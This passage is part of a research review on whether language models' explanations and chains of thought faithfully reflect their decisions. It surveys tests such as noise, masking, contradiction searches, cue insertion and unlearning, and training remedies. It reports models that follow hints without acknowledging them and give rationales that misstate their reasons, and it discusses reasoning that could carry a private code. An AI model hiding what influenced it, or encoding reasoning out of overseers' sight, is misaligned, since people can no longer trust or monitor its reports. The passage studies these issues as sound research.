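Above a variance of 20, the quality score rises again even though the rationales do not improve, probably because the reader starts to ignore them. At 30, the word "indigestion" could still mislead a reader, but at 35 the rationale contains nothing that could. Label accuracy falls to zero, below chance, because the model stops writing "explanation:" between the label and the rationale, and the researchers counted outputs without it as wrong.

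This is weak evidence of shared reasoning. At a variance of 20 the model can barely write a sentence, so anything that depends on the input would probably fail at about that point. Two separately trained networks, one for labels and one for rationales, might also fail together, but the study did not test this.

The joint model also writes its label first, so a changed label can change the rationale that follows. For the question about where a man would install air conditioning, noise with a variance of 20 changed the answer from "house" to "movie theatre". The new rationale was "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie", which repeats the new label but gives no sensible reason for it.

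A label and its rationale can also both be stable without being related. In another example, the model answered "stress" and gave the rationale "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". The label stayed the same up to a variance of 15, and the rationale, which has nothing to do with stress, barely changed.

### Removing important words

The second test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the words that matter for the label also matter for the rationale. Let x_i be the embedding of input token i, and let l_k be the score that the network gives to the k-th token of its output. The gradient of l_k with respect to x_i measures how much a tiny change in the embedding would change that score. Adding up the absolute values of the gradient's components gives a single number:

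a_k(x_i) = ‖∂l_k / ∂x_i‖₁

T5 writes the label and the rationale as one string, so a token's total importance splits into two parts:

Σ_k a_k(x_i) = Σ_{k in label} a_k(x_i) + Σ_{k in rationale} a_k(x_i)

Gradients can be unreliable guides to importance, so Wiegreffe and colleagues tested them by masking tokens. They masked the 10, 20 or 30 percent of tokens ranked highest by gradient in every training and test example, then trained a new model on the masked text. Without retraining, accuracy might have fallen only because the model had not seen masked text before. For comparison, they trained other models with the same share of tokens masked at random. Masking the tokens ranked most important for one output harmed that output more than random masking did, which supports the gradient rankings.

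The next test masked the tokens most important for one output, either the label or the rationale, and measured the effect on the other. On CoS-E v1.0, masking the tokens most important for the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the tokens most important for the label. Masking the tokens most important for the label also harmed the rationales more than random masking did. The other two datasets also showed agreement between the tokens important for the label and those important for the rationale.

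The effect on rationales takes some interpretation because, as in the noise test, the quality score falls as rationales get worse, then rises once the reader starts to ignore them. A lower score therefore means more damage before the turning point and less damage after it.

The standard for agreement was also low, since only one of the two cross-effects had to differ notably from random masking. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticized both tests for loose thresholds and unjustified design choices. Words like "hamburger" and "friends" carry much of the question's content, so almost any task would depend on them more than on "while" or "a". Because each masked version requires a new network, the test shows that certain words are informative for both tasks but not that the original network used them in a single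 process.

### A model that would pass both tests

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. To see why they are not sufficient, suppose a joint model uses the correlation between "sleeping" and contradiction in e-SNLI, and predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", whatever the premise. It then finds the activity in the premise and fills in the template "A person cannot be [activity] and sleeping at the same time." If the premise is about a man playing guitar and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping", the model gives the right label and a convincing rationale.

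Suppose a joint model predicts the label from the word "sleeping" alone and uses a template to write a rationale about a conflict between two activities. Enough noise to hide "sleeping" would ruin both the label and the rationale, so the model would show robustness equivalence. Masking the word would also harm both, so the model would show feature importance agreement. Yet the rationale would misdescribe how the model chose the label, and deleting the template would leave every label unchanged.

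Changing the premise exposes the shortcut. If the man is napping on a bench, the model still predicts "contradiction" and generates the explanation that a person cannot nap and sleep at the same time.

The two properties may not even be strictly necessary for faithfulness. A rationale is a whole sentence and a label is often only one or two words, so moderate noise could garble a faithful rationale while leaving the label intact.

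### Contradictory explanations

Some tests search for inputs that produce absurd rationales like the one about napping. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs of contradictory explanations. They first trained a network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They then used rules to create contradictory versions of each explanation that the tested model gave on e-SNLI, for example by deleting "not" or by putting its content into wording typical of another label. For each contradictory version, the network generated a hypothesis that might lead the tested model to produce it, and the team gave the model that hypothesis with the original premise.

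In one example, the premise was that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment and gave the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis was just "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and gave the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The team checked 100 of them by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the pairs are realistic, equal to 4.5 percent of the 9,824 test examples. Three earlier attempts to find contradictions by hand had found none.

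The tested model was the strict pipeline with attention from the original e-SNLI study, not a joint model. Its label depends only on its explanation, so it did predict "contradiction" from the statement that snowboarding is not done outside. The explanation was false but faithful in the pipeline's formal sense, so a contradiction does not prove unfaithfulness.

Camburu and colleagues made the same point with an imaginary model that answers questions about a picture of a dog. The model might recognize the dog when asked about animals but miss it when asked about huskies. Its explanations, "there is a dog" and "there is no dog", would contradict each other, but both could be faithful.

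In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) built a faster search for contradictory explanations and tried it on WT5, a joint model with 220 million parameters. Given a premise about a man on a dirt bike and the hypothesis that he is on a motorbike, WT5 explained that "A dirt bike is a motorbike." When the hypothesis was that he is riding a motorbike, it explained that "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."

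| Dataset | Model | Examples with a contradiction (%) | Proposed contradictions that the model produced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | WT5 (joint) | 12.88 | 1.70 |
| e-SNLI | NILE (two-stage) | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | WT5 (joint) | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | CAGE (two-stage) | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The joint model, WT5, contradicted itself on more examples than the two-stage models. On e-SNLI, however, NILE produced a larger share of the contradictions that the search proposed, so the ranking depends on the measure. The models also differ in much more than their design, since NILE uses GPT-2 and RoBERTa while WT5 uses T5. On CoS-E, the search found only 13 contradictions for WT5.

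These rates depend on how good the search is, so a low rate may just mean that the search was weak. The 2019 method took ten days to test WT5 on e-SNLI and found contradictions for 2.19 percent of examples, while the new one took 40 minutes and found them for 12.88 percent. Giving the models relevant facts from a knowledge base reduced the rates for all three, but WT5's rate on e-SNLI fell only to 11.45 percent.

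### Inserted words and reconstructed inputs

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested all four designs from the two-by-two study by Hase and colleagues, again using T5-Base. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing designs, although none of the four is a strict pipeline.

The counterfactual test inserts words into the input until the label changes. The explanation of the new label counts as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words. For example, given a premise about a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, a model labelled the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" as neutral. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the label to contradiction, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention blue.

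A trained editor proposed up to 16 insertions for each example, and the team also tried random adjectives and adverbs.

The input reconstruction test turns the explanation into a new input. If the reasons in the explanation are sufficient, the model should give the new input the same label. One model labelled a pair neutral, with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, the same model predicted entailment instead of neutral.

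The team also used ComVE, a dataset in which the model picks which of two sentences goes against common sense. Here, the test replaces the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. A joint model correctly rejected "Monkeys have long necks", explaining that "Monkeys have short necks." When it had to choose between those two sentences, it rejected its own explanation.

The table gives the percentage of all test examples for which each test found an unfaithful explanation.

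| Design | Insertion: e-SNLI | Insertion: CoS-E | Insertion: ComVE | Reconstruction: e-SNLI | Reconstruction: ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, from input only | 34.63 | 51.06 | 48.20 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| One model, answer-conditioned | 31.05 | 48.62 | 42.90 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Two-stage, from input only | 35.63 | 59.04 | 48.70 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Two-stage, answer-conditioned | 37.04 | 52.02 | 51.90 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

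In the insertion test, the single model had a lower failure rate than the two-stage model with the same conditioning in all six comparisons. Some of this advantage came from its labels changing less often, because an explanation can fail only if an insertion changes the label. Among examples whose label changed, the single model did better in four of the six comparisons. In the reconstruction test, single models did slightly better on e-SNLI and much worse on ComVE. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that no design was consistently more faithful than the others.

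The low reconstruction rates on e-SNLI are misleading. The method relies on standard phrasings in the explanations, so it could build a new input for only 39 to 45 percent of examples. Among those, 17 to 24 percent of explanations failed the test. The method could not build inputs from CoS-E explanations at all.

The insertion rates also don't measure how often explanations are unfaithful in general. Trying more insertions would probably raise the rates. An inserted word might also change the label indirectly, by making the model give more weight to another part of the text. An explanation that mentions that other part would be at least partly faithful but would still fail the test. The team assumed such cases are rare but didn't test this. Some insertions also make odd sentences, such as one about "a semi-formal drummer".

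### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank call tests like these self-consistency tests and argue that they do not measure faithfulness. The tests only check whether a model's outputs fit together, while faithfulness concerns the process that produced a prediction. A model could keep its answers and explanations consistent even if it produced them with entirely separate parameters, and it could also contradict itself while using shared ones. They add that a pass is always provisional, since the next edit might reveal an inconsistency.

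Several tests were run on the same 11 language models. On e-SNLI, Llama-2-7B passed a test of explanations written before the answer on 1 percent of examples, and a test of explanations written after the answer on 65 percent. Some disagreement is reasonable because these are different kinds of explanation, but pass rates ranged from 1 to 58 percent even among the tests of explanations written before the answer.

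Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then calculates how similar the two patterns are. CC-SHAP is close to feature importance agreement, but it gives a score for each example and needs no retraining. They say that it, too, measures self-consistency, though it comes closer to the model's internal workings.

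A defender of the tests could accept these objections and still argue that self-consistency is worth checking. Wiegreffe and colleagues presented their tests as a sanity check, and Parcalabescu and Frank agree that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness. But if it were strictly necessary, every failure would prove unfaithfulness. The dog example shows that some failures don't, so a failure is better treated as a reason to investigate.

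Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical. They consider tests that alter the input unsuitable for language models because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, deleting a comma can change an answer, and a model may answer from memory after the relevant words are removed. The first problem does not affect Wiegreffe and colleagues' T5 models, which always choose the most probable next token, but the other two might.

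Another response is to intervene on something closer to the decision than the input. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests models that write an intermediate structure before deciding. It checks whether the decision matches what the structure implies, then edits the structure and checks again. This can reveal a model that based its decision directly on the input and only happened to agree with its stated reason. The test doesn't work for answer-first models, because their label comes before any text that researchers could edit.

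*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) intervenes inside the network. It identifies concepts that are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons in writing, removes them from the direct answer's computation, and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A large fall shows that the shared concepts helped cause the answer. The imaginary model that relies on "sleeping" could still pass such a test without ever comparing the two activities, because that concept is active in both outputs and does cause the label.

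### Testing the tests

Researchers normally can't check these methods against a model's real reasons, because they don't know what those reasons are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to solve this by creating models whose reasons they knew. They changed the facts a model relied on, mostly by putting new ones in its prompt. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version might treat her as a researcher and another as a lawyer. Both answer "no", but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one version is unfaithful to the other.

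Zaman and Srivastava define a metric's diagnosticity as the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. They treat 0.5 as chance level. They tested seven metrics on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four tasks. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on every task, and none did so on the task that required several steps of reasoning. The most reliable metric, which paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored between 0.509 and 0.609, and was significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight combinations of model and task.

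A simpler version of Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test, using random words, scored 0.000 every time. The test gives only a pass or a fail, so two explanations often receive the same score, and Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures. Simulatability scored between 0.005 and 0.077, probably for the same reason. When Zaman and Srivastava changed another pass-or-fail metric to use the model's probabilities, its score on one task rose from 0.030 to 0.752. The near-zero scores show that these tests cannot rank two explanations of the same answer, not that they score unfaithful explanations higher.

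CC-SHAP is a fairer case because it gives graded scores. For explanations written after the answer, its diagnosticity ranged from 0.345 to 0.898. Both extremes come from a task on analogies, where the attempt to alter the models' beliefs may have failed, since the models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability less than half the time. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP scored between 0.466 and 0.560, which is close to chance.

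Zaman and Srivastava did not evaluate robustness equivalence or feature importance agreement, so the accuracy of those two tests is still unknown. CC-SHAP's results are not encouraging for feature importance agreement, because both methods are based on the idea that the same input words should matter for the answer and the explanation. In a related result, Sun found that training a model to do better on one metric for chain-of-thought reasoning did not consistently improve its scores on the others.

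## Evidence from large language models

A developer can build either design from one general-purpose large language model without training anything, because the model can write rationales, predict answers or do both. The designs then differ only in the order in which the model writes the rationale and the answer, and in the text included in each call.

### Both designs from one model

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about an imaginary people called Huhulians. Thirty percent of Huhulians own a TV, and 24 percent of TV owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four TVs? The correct choice is (D), 7.2 percent. A developer could put this question to a model in four ways.

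| What the developer does | Design | What the answer can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an answer, then a reason | I→OR, answer-first | The question |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | I→OR, rationale-first | The question and the reasoning |
| Sends the question and the reasoning to a new call | I→R; IR→O | The question and the reasoning |
| Sends only the reasoning and the answer choices to a new call | I→R; R→O | The reasoning and the choices |

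When a model answers first, the reason it gives afterward can't affect its choice. A model that reasons first multiplies 24 percent by 30 percent before it picks an option, but it can still go back to the question and ignore its arithmetic. In the strict pipeline, the second call receives the arithmetic but not the question. The developer also has to delete any closing line such as "The correct answer is choice (D)", because the second call could copy it.

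A pipeline can use the same model for both calls. In a single run, the model can use its internal activations from the question while it writes the answer. A new call starts without those activations and receives only the text the developer passes on. If that text leaves out the question, the strict pipeline's guarantee holds even if both calls go to the same model.

Reasoning models first write a rationale in a long chain of thought, often called thinking tokens, and may then include another in their answer to the user. The thinking tokens can influence the decision, but the explanation in the answer may only justify a decision the model has already made.

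### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning written before the answer can still be incomplete. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts containing cues that favoured a particular option. In one version, they reordered the choices in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often produced reasoning that supported the favoured option without mentioning the cue. When the cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 points across 13 tasks.

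A strict pipeline probably would not have solved this problem. The first call would still have received the cue and could have produced the same biased reasoning, which the second call would then have followed.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues described the prompts of Turpin and colleagues as adversarial and looked at more ordinary conditions. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences, and then interfered with them in four ways:

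1. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
2. They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
3. They replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots.
4. They had a language model reword the start of the reasoning without seeing the question.

In the Huhulian example, the mistaken sentence changed 24 percent to 20 percent. The model then calculated 6 percent and chose 4.67 percent, although the correct figure was still in the question.

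The table shows how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning. 0 means the answer never changed, and 1 means it always did. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Test | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
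| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on the three science tests, compared with more than 60 percent on algebra. Reasoning can also influence answers without improving them, as it did on LogiQA. The figures for added mistakes may be somewhat too high, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning again and could have reached a different answer by chance.

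Replacing the written reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy above what the model achieved without reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning does not come only from the extra computation that more text allows. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that its exact phrasing encodes hidden information.

Larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and as the problems became easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model can often predict the answer confidently without reasoning.

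### Why larger models can also look more faithful

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in 75 models from 13 families. Larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure in the study.

Their approach builds on the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, which checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer. A model could pass that test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. One of the measures that Siegel and colleagues introduced, phi-CCT, prevents this by also counting the insertions that made no difference. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

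phi-CCT = Corr(the insertion changed the answer, the explanation mentions the insertion)

Suppose that 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and that the explanations mention 40 of these and 10 of the other 50. The correlation is (40 · 40 − 10 · 10) / (50 · 50) = 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion would get no credit, because its mentions would not depend on whether the insertion changed the answer.

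A short explanation has to leave out weak influences, while a long one may include irrelevant details. A second new measure, F-AUROC, therefore accounts for how well a model can explain itself at different levels of detail.

The two trends are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lanham and colleagues measured whether the written reasoning affects the answer. A large model that doesn't need the reasoning will score low, even if it describes the grounds for its answer well. Siegel and colleagues measured whether the explanation mentions what affected the answer. Even an explanation written after the answer can do that. In the simulation tests of Mayne and colleagues, larger models did better only up to a point.

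### Hints that reasoning models don't mention

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adapted Turpin and colleagues' test to reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint. If the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39 percent of the time.

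Such rates depend heavily on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers to models' reasoning in a similar hint test and got overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent. For hints in which somebody suggests an answer, the rates differed by 43 percentage points.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the thinking tokens and answer text of 12 open-weight reasoning models in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the answer text would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. In 11.8 percent, the model did not acknowledge it in either text. The share of cases in which the two texts diverged ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* found a similar gap for GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its thinking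 traces and none of its answers, although those figures come from simple keyword matching.

These results suggest that the text before an answer reveals more than the text after it. They don't isolate the effect of order, because the answer text is also shorter and written for a user, who may not want a list of everything the model considered.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. The paper takes cases that a hint test has classified as unfaithful and replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as faithful because the answer depended on it. This fairly corrects the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. But reasoning that leaves out a professor's opinion would still mislead a user who wants to know whether that opinion swayed the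 model.

A hint could change a model's answer by causing one obviously bad step in its reasoning, or by slightly biasing many steps that each look reasonable. *Thought Branches* (2025) tests which of these happens by restarting the reasoning many times from different points and comparing the distributions of answers.

### Making a model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning does not delete the knowledge behind it, so the model may reconstruct the missing step. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model's parameters. Their method is called FUR, for Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which uses the same method, describes how it works.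 The researchers split a chain of thought into steps, train the model to forget one step, and check whether its answer changes. Training minimizes

(2/β) · average of log(1 + (p_new(step) / p_old(step))^β)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives to the step before and during unlearning, and β is a setting. The value falls as the step becomes less likely. A second term penalizes changes in how the model handles other reasoning steps, so that it forgets as little else as possible.

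Tutek and colleagues tested four language models on four multiple-choice datasets. Making a model forget a key step often changed its prediction, and its new chains of thought then supported different answers. This is evidence that the original steps expressed knowledge that the model used. However, the steps that most affected the prediction were often not the ones people found most plausible, which fits the earlier findings that human ratings are a poor guide to faithfulness.

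A negative result is harder to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. A positive result could also come from accidental damage to related knowledge. The second term limits this damage but cannot rule it out.

### Whether to ask for the reasoning first

Few studies directly compare giving the rationale first with giving the answer first. In the PINTO experiments described earlier, rationale-first T5 models were less accurate than answer-first ones on all four datasets, but their rationales had higher LAS scores. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning first improved accuracy slightly on most tests and greatly on algebra. The best order for accuracy therefore seems to depend on the model and on how much calculation the task requires.

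In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied order in models that act as judges. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each chose the better of two summaries. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers labeled each summary as the work of a language model or of older summarization software, and sometimes swapped the labels.

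The study compared three procedures. A verdict-first judge chose a summary and then gave a short explanation. A criteria-guided judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. An evidence-first judge wrote notes on the same four criteria, with quotations, and then had to score the summaries from the notes alone. The table gives the range across the five models.

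| Result | Verdict-first (%) | Criteria-guided (%) | Evidence-first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called two equivalent summaries a tie, without labels | About 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Changed the verdict after learning that the labels were false | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |
| Verdicts that moved towards a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |

Evidence-first judging was the most stable in all three tests. Thinking about criteria did not make judges more resistant to padding, and may have given them more ways to justify a preference for length. But Tapwal and colleagues' printed prompt for this procedure asks for the verdict before the explanation, so these judges may not have written any reasoning first.

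The evidence-first procedure is not a strict pipeline either, because the prompt printed in the paper still includes the document, the summaries and the labels, and only instructs the judge to rely on its notes. Some of the procedure's stability may also come from the judge calling so many pairs a tie, which leaves fewer preferences for a label to reverse. The study used one run per condition and reported no confidence intervals. Its results support collecting evidence before making a decision, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the order.

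### Training explanations to match behaviour

One remedy for unfaithful explanations is to train the model to give better ones. However, nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on, since a model's reasons differ from a person's and from another model's. Two recent projects derive the training signal from the model's own behaviour. In both, the model answers before it explains, so the explanation cannot affect the answer, and training aims to make the explanation an accurate report on that decision.

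#### Learning to name the important word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, started by finding the word that mattered most to each prediction. They hid one word w at a time and measured how far the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell:

influence(w) = p(ŷ | text) − p(ŷ | text with w hidden)

For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the most influential word might be "hate". The researchers used this word to create three kinds of explanation: one names the word, one repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and one changes the sentence to reverse the prediction, as in "I love waking up early". They trained Tulu-2 models on 50,000 explanations of one kind, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to prevent forgetting.

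An explanation passes the test from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) if the edit it implies changes the model's answer. Madsen and colleagues found that the faithfulness of self-explanations varied widely by model and dataset. The table shows pass rates on a sentiment task.

| Explanation | 7 billion parameters: before → after (%) | 13 billion parameters: before → after (%) |
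|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 12.0 → 30.0 | 14.0 → 25.5 |
| Blanking out the word | 10.2 → 27.1 | 11.0 → 20.4 |
| Reversing the prediction | 17.3 → 24.1 | 30.3 → 59.5 |

Across three tasks, training on constructed explanations raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 comparisons. In most cases, training on correct labels instead had little effect or made explanations worse. The rates remain low partly because hiding a single word often cannot change the answer. Even the constructed explanations that named the most influential word passed only 34.2 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30.4 percent for the larger one, and the trained models' pass rates were fairly close to these.

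On the sentiment task, models trained to name the word also got better at the other two kinds of explanation. The larger model also gained 7.2 points on natural language inference and 4.4 on news topics, although it hadn't been trained on either task. Models trained on the other two kinds of explanation transferred poorly to new tasks.

Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but after the 13-billion-parameter model learned to name words, its accuracy fell from 81.5 to 59.7 percent on news topics and from 81.4 to 65.3 percent on inference. A less reliable classifier might change its answer more easily when a word is removed, which would raise the pass rate without improving the explanations. Accuracy rose on sentiment, so this problem is less likely to explain the gains in the table.

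#### Rewarding disclosure

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on free-text explanations. In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model predicts that Jordan wants to be helpful. Adding "secretly" to the text might change the prediction to "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new prediction should mention the secrecy.

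The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an inserted cue that changed the answer or omits an inserted cue that did not change it, and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the model writes 16 explanations, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the examples contain influential cues, so always mentioning the cue yields no more reward than never mentioning it.

The cues were either random words or opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The table gives phi-CCT scores before and after training on the same kind of cue. The familiar datasets are e-SNLI and Social IQa, which asks about social situations, and the new ones are ComVE and StrategyQA.

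| Model | Cue | Familiar datasets: before → after | New datasets: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The models clearly learned to report opinions, and this carried over to new datasets. Reporting random words did not carry over, and those scores stayed close to zero. Transfer between the two kinds of cue was weak. Cheah and colleagues emphasize a score of 0.178 for Llama and describe it as transfer from random words to opinions, but their results table shows it as transfer from opinions to random words. Qwen showed no transfer in that direction.

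They also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. The models improved at this, but still failed to mention the cues in their explanations. Identifying a cue's influence when asked and mentioning it in an explanation seem to be separate skills that need separate training.

The reward depends on matching words, which can misjudge an explanation. When the inserted word was "smilingly", untrained Qwen wrote that the second sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", but the software did not count this as a mention. A trained version gave nearly the same reason using the word "smilingly" and received full credit. Another trained model received credit for repeating an answer choice that contained the odd word "tutorially", without stating that the word had affected its decision. Some of the gain may therefore come from changes in wording.

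Cheah and colleagues used the original model to determine which cues were influential and did not update these labels as the model changed. They note that the trained model's decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, which would also raise the score.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

Another remedy changes the design so that the answer has to depend on the reasoning. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a limited amount of reasoning and then answer without seeing the question. "Markovian" means that the next output depends only on the current state, which here is the written reasoning. Information flows as in a strict pipeline, although one network writes both the reasoning and the answer.

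For a question with a known answer, the reward is

reward = ln p_θ(answer | R) − ln p_0(answer | R_0)

Here R is the reasoning of the model in training, p_θ is the probability it gives to the correct answer, and R_0 and p_0 are the equivalents for the original model. If the original model's reasoning makes the correct answer 20 percent likely and the new reasoning makes it 60 percent likely, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. A penalty keeps the new reasoning close to what the original model might have written.

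No gradient can pass through the written words, so Viteri and colleagues sampled several rationales for each question and reinforced the better ones. The same network reads the rationales, so a second part of the gradient trains it to use them better. Errors in the answer therefore affect how the model writes its rationales, unlike in the T5 pipeline of Wiegreffe and colleagues.

On addition problems, the untrained model listed the numbers and then gave a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time, starting with "6 + 89 = 95".

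For comparison, the researchers trained a second version that was identical except that it could see the question when it answered. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Question visible | Question hidden | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.3 | 57.1 | −6.2 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 78.6 | 79.9 | +1.3 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68.7 | 55.5 | −13.2 |
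| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 43.3 | 42.3 | −1.0 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 97.0 | 98.0 | +1.0 |
| Average | 70.2 | 66.6 | −3.6 |

This experiment isolates the effect of hiding the input. Accuracy drops slightly on average but sharply on MMLU, perhaps because the reasoning has to convey both the content of the question and the answer choices. The untrained model's average of 19.2 percent is a poor baseline. It scored 21.4 percent on MMLU, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices, so part of the gain from training probably comes from learning the format.

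When Viteri and colleagues deleted or garbled parts of the reasoning, the version without the question lost 8.9 more points of accuracy on average than the version with it. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC, but on addition the version with the question lost slightly more. The version without the question depends on its reasoning by design, so this test mainly shows how much the other version can recover from the question.

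#### The risk of a private code

A writer and reader trained together could develop a code that people cannot understand, as in the pipeline that highlights a comma to signal a negative review. The risk may be greater when both are the same network. Viteri and colleagues rely on the penalty for unusual text to discourage such codes, and they tested for them by giving Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to other models. As training went on, the reasoning became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, which is probably too weak to decode anything sophisticated.

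That is good evidence against an elaborate code, but it doesn't rule out a simpler shortcut. The model could work out the answer while reading the question, then write it down with a few plausible steps. GPT-2 could use that text too. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation. They consider the shortcut unlikely for hard problems, because the model can do only limited computation before it starts to write. This argument is weaker for easy questions, where Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning rarely changed the answer.

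### Whether random variation spoils the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues' objection about random variation is most serious for tests that run each prompt only once. If a model chooses one of two answers 80 percent of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 2 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 32 percent of the time. A researcher who adds a hint to the second run could easily mistake this variation for the hint's effect.

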